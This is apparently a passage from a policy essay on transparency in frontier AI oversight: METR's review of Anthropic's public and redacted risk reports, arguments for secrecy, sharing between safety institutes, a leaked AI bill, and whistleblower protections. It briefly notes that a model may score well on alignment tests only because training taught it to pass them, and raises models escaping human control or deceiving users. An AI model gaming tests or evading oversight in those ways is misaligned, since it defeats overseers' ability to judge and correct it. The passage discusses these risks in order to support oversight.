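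Access did reveal a gap between Anthropic's public and internal accounts. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

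The public sentence was defensible, but it was more reassuring than the private version justified. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders without access to the private version would have had little basis for raising that possibility.

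### The case for secrecy, and the reply

Anthropic says it withholds some information because it would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, because it is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, defended the November redactions on commercial grounds. He acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

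That argument should carry some weight with people who worry about safety, since they mostly want AI development to go more slowly. It is strongest for algorithms and much weaker for the check that Anthropic dropped, because the share of compute that a company spends on safety reveals little about how it trains its models. But the company decides which facts are commercially sensitive, and the embarrassing ones may be among them.

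The security argument applies to evaluators too, since every organisation that holds secrets is another place to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available models at METR's expense. In May they probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. Having evaluators work on company equipment reduces this risk and also gives the company more control over what they can take away. Anthropic and OpenAI both now arrange for evaluators to work on site.

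The researcher Ajeya Cotra replies that secrecy fails for a reason specific to AI. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies don't make structured claims about risk that anyone could verify or falsify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. A good score on a test of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) may show only that training taught the model to pass the test. If standards have to come from researchers arguing over evidence, private judgments that nobody else can examine can't produce them.

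This also weakens the hope that a trusted body could inspect a company and publish only a verdict. Nuclear inspectors have agreed ways to account for uranium, but there is no agreed measure of a model's safety, so the value of a verdict depends on how much people trust whoever gives it.

Cotra's argument does not require companies to publish their algorithms. Much of the evidence about whether a model deceives its users would be of little use to a competitor, and METR published its assessment of four companies in early 2026 with few important gaps. The redactions could also expire. Anthropic's estimate of its algorithmic progress in October 2026 will probably be much less useful to a rival in two years. Until the redactions expire, the company could show the redacted evidence to a second evaluator, who would report only whether it supported the first evaluator's conclusion.

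### Sharing between national institutes

Governments see some of this information through AI safety institutes, public bodies that test frontier models. Those of Britain and the United States, which have since changed their names, helped set up an international network in 2024. Most of its members have no frontier developers at home. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes which findings these two institutes should pass on to the rest, depending on whether the information belongs to a company and what harm a leak could do:

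| Tier | Examples | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers" | Standards for testing and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident | The whole network, by default |
| "Gray area" | Unfinished safety research, risk forecasts, detailed testing methods, test results once a model is on the market | Decide case by case |
| "High trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, reports of cyberattacks on companies, model weights | Not the network, but perhaps a few allies |

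Safety testing methods can be dangerous if they leak. To find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, testers have to learn how to get that help from it, and a leaked method would teach others to do the same.

Thurnherr's main worry about companies is that they would stop cooperating. Where the law does not compel them to share, a company that saw its secrets spread too widely could tell its institute less. The institute might not notice, because it cannot ask for a document it doesn't know about. Joint work on standards would also suffer. The US government depends on company cooperation for early access to new models, which the executive order of June 2026 leaves voluntary.

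Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company values its good relations with governments at 10 points and would lose 100 if its test results reached a competitor. Each institute that holds the results has a 2 per cent chance of leaking them. With one institute, the expected loss is 2 points, so the company shares. With ten, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent, and the expected loss is about 18 points. The company would share with five institutes but not six. Its home institute might leak nothing and still lose the company's cooperation because of what a partner did.

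The argument is a prediction that no actual leak from an institute has tested. Thurnherr notes that the argument would matter less if governments gained the power to demand the information. A company under a legal duty could still interpret the duty narrowly, but it couldn't stop sharing information altogether. The proposal also supports publishing the rules of the US–China incident channel, because definitions of an incident are in its safest tier.

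### The leak of Anthropic's bill

These agreements would matter less if a law set their terms, and companies are trying to influence such a law. On 16 October 2026, the day after Anthropic announced METR's access, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the bill's contents and the reaction to it.

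Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Three provisions stood out:

- **Evaluators** would need no licence. That would make it easier for new organisations to enter the field, but harder to keep out an evaluator that depends on the developer for business.
- **Blocking a model** would require the government to show a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A regulator who thought a model had a one in ten chance of enabling a disaster within two years might well fail that test.
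- **State laws** would partly give way to the federal one. Depending on the wording, this might have affected rules such as California's.

Anthropic responded on the third point. It said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

Castle and Pelc found that leaks in trade talks were mostly defensive. This leak worked offensively on at least one clause, because it moved a company towards accepting more regulation than its draft provided for. It is the clearest such case in AI so far, as the leak of the Paris summit statement changed nothing of substance.

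This leak had a better chance of succeeding because the bill was still a proposal, whereas diplomats had nearly finished the Paris text when it leaked. Anthropic could also rewrite its draft without asking dozens of governments. And a company that presents itself as unusually careful about safety has more to lose from being accused of weakness than one that openly opposes regulation, so the same leak from another company might have achieved nothing.

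The gain was limited. Anthropic promised to rewrite the clause that would have removed existing protections, but The Next Web reported no similar promise about licences or the court test, where critics wanted new protections. This roughly fits Fehrler and Hahn's committee experiment, in which the threat of leaks protected the existing rules. Anthropic's promise to make the wording more precise also doesn't commit it to leaving state laws alone.

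It is also uncertain whether the leaker wanted stronger rules. A congressional aide who supported the rival bill would have had that motive, but a company that opposed any federal law might have leaked the text defensively, to embarrass the most prominent sponsor of one. Anthropic was showing the text around Congress, so many people could have passed it on. Whatever the motive, the critics' response determined the leak's effect.

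Confidentiality seems to have done Anthropic little good here. If the clause on state laws was just imprecise, outside lawyers would probably have spotted the problem in a public draft, and the company could have corrected it without appearing to retreat. Gerard Smith found similar faults in the SALT announcement over a single breakfast, but a day too late to correct them.

### Employees who disclose problems

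The person who gave the bill to Politico probably broke a confidence without exposing any danger, so whistleblower rules would offer little protection. Staff who speak out about a dangerous model would be exposing a danger, but until recently their contracts could make that very expensive. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms.

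The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed. They accepted that staff should protect trade secrets when an adequate way to raise concerns existed.

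California's law protects employees who work on assessing or managing the gravest risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep the person who made the report informed about what happens. The law does not give these employees a right to take confidential material to a journalist, and it gives less protection to an engineer outside the safety teams who notices something alarming.

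Companies have been slow to publish their own whistleblowing rules. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group that grades developers on safety, Anthropic said it expected to share more about its policy publicly soon. Staff can hardly rely on protections whose terms outsiders cannot compare or criticise. In the Paris Call of November 2026, governments promised staff confidential reporting channels, but they have not yet delivered them.

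Embedded evaluators may turn out to be the most practical route for employees to raise concerns. Anthropic says they can speak directly to employees and report incidents, and OpenAI's protocols include a section on discussions with staff. An employee who confides in an embedded evaluator doesn't have to find a journalist or break a contract, and the evaluator can judge whether the concern is serious. The company may still be able to redact what the employee revealed. At Anthropic, METR could then tell readers that something important was missing, but not what it was.
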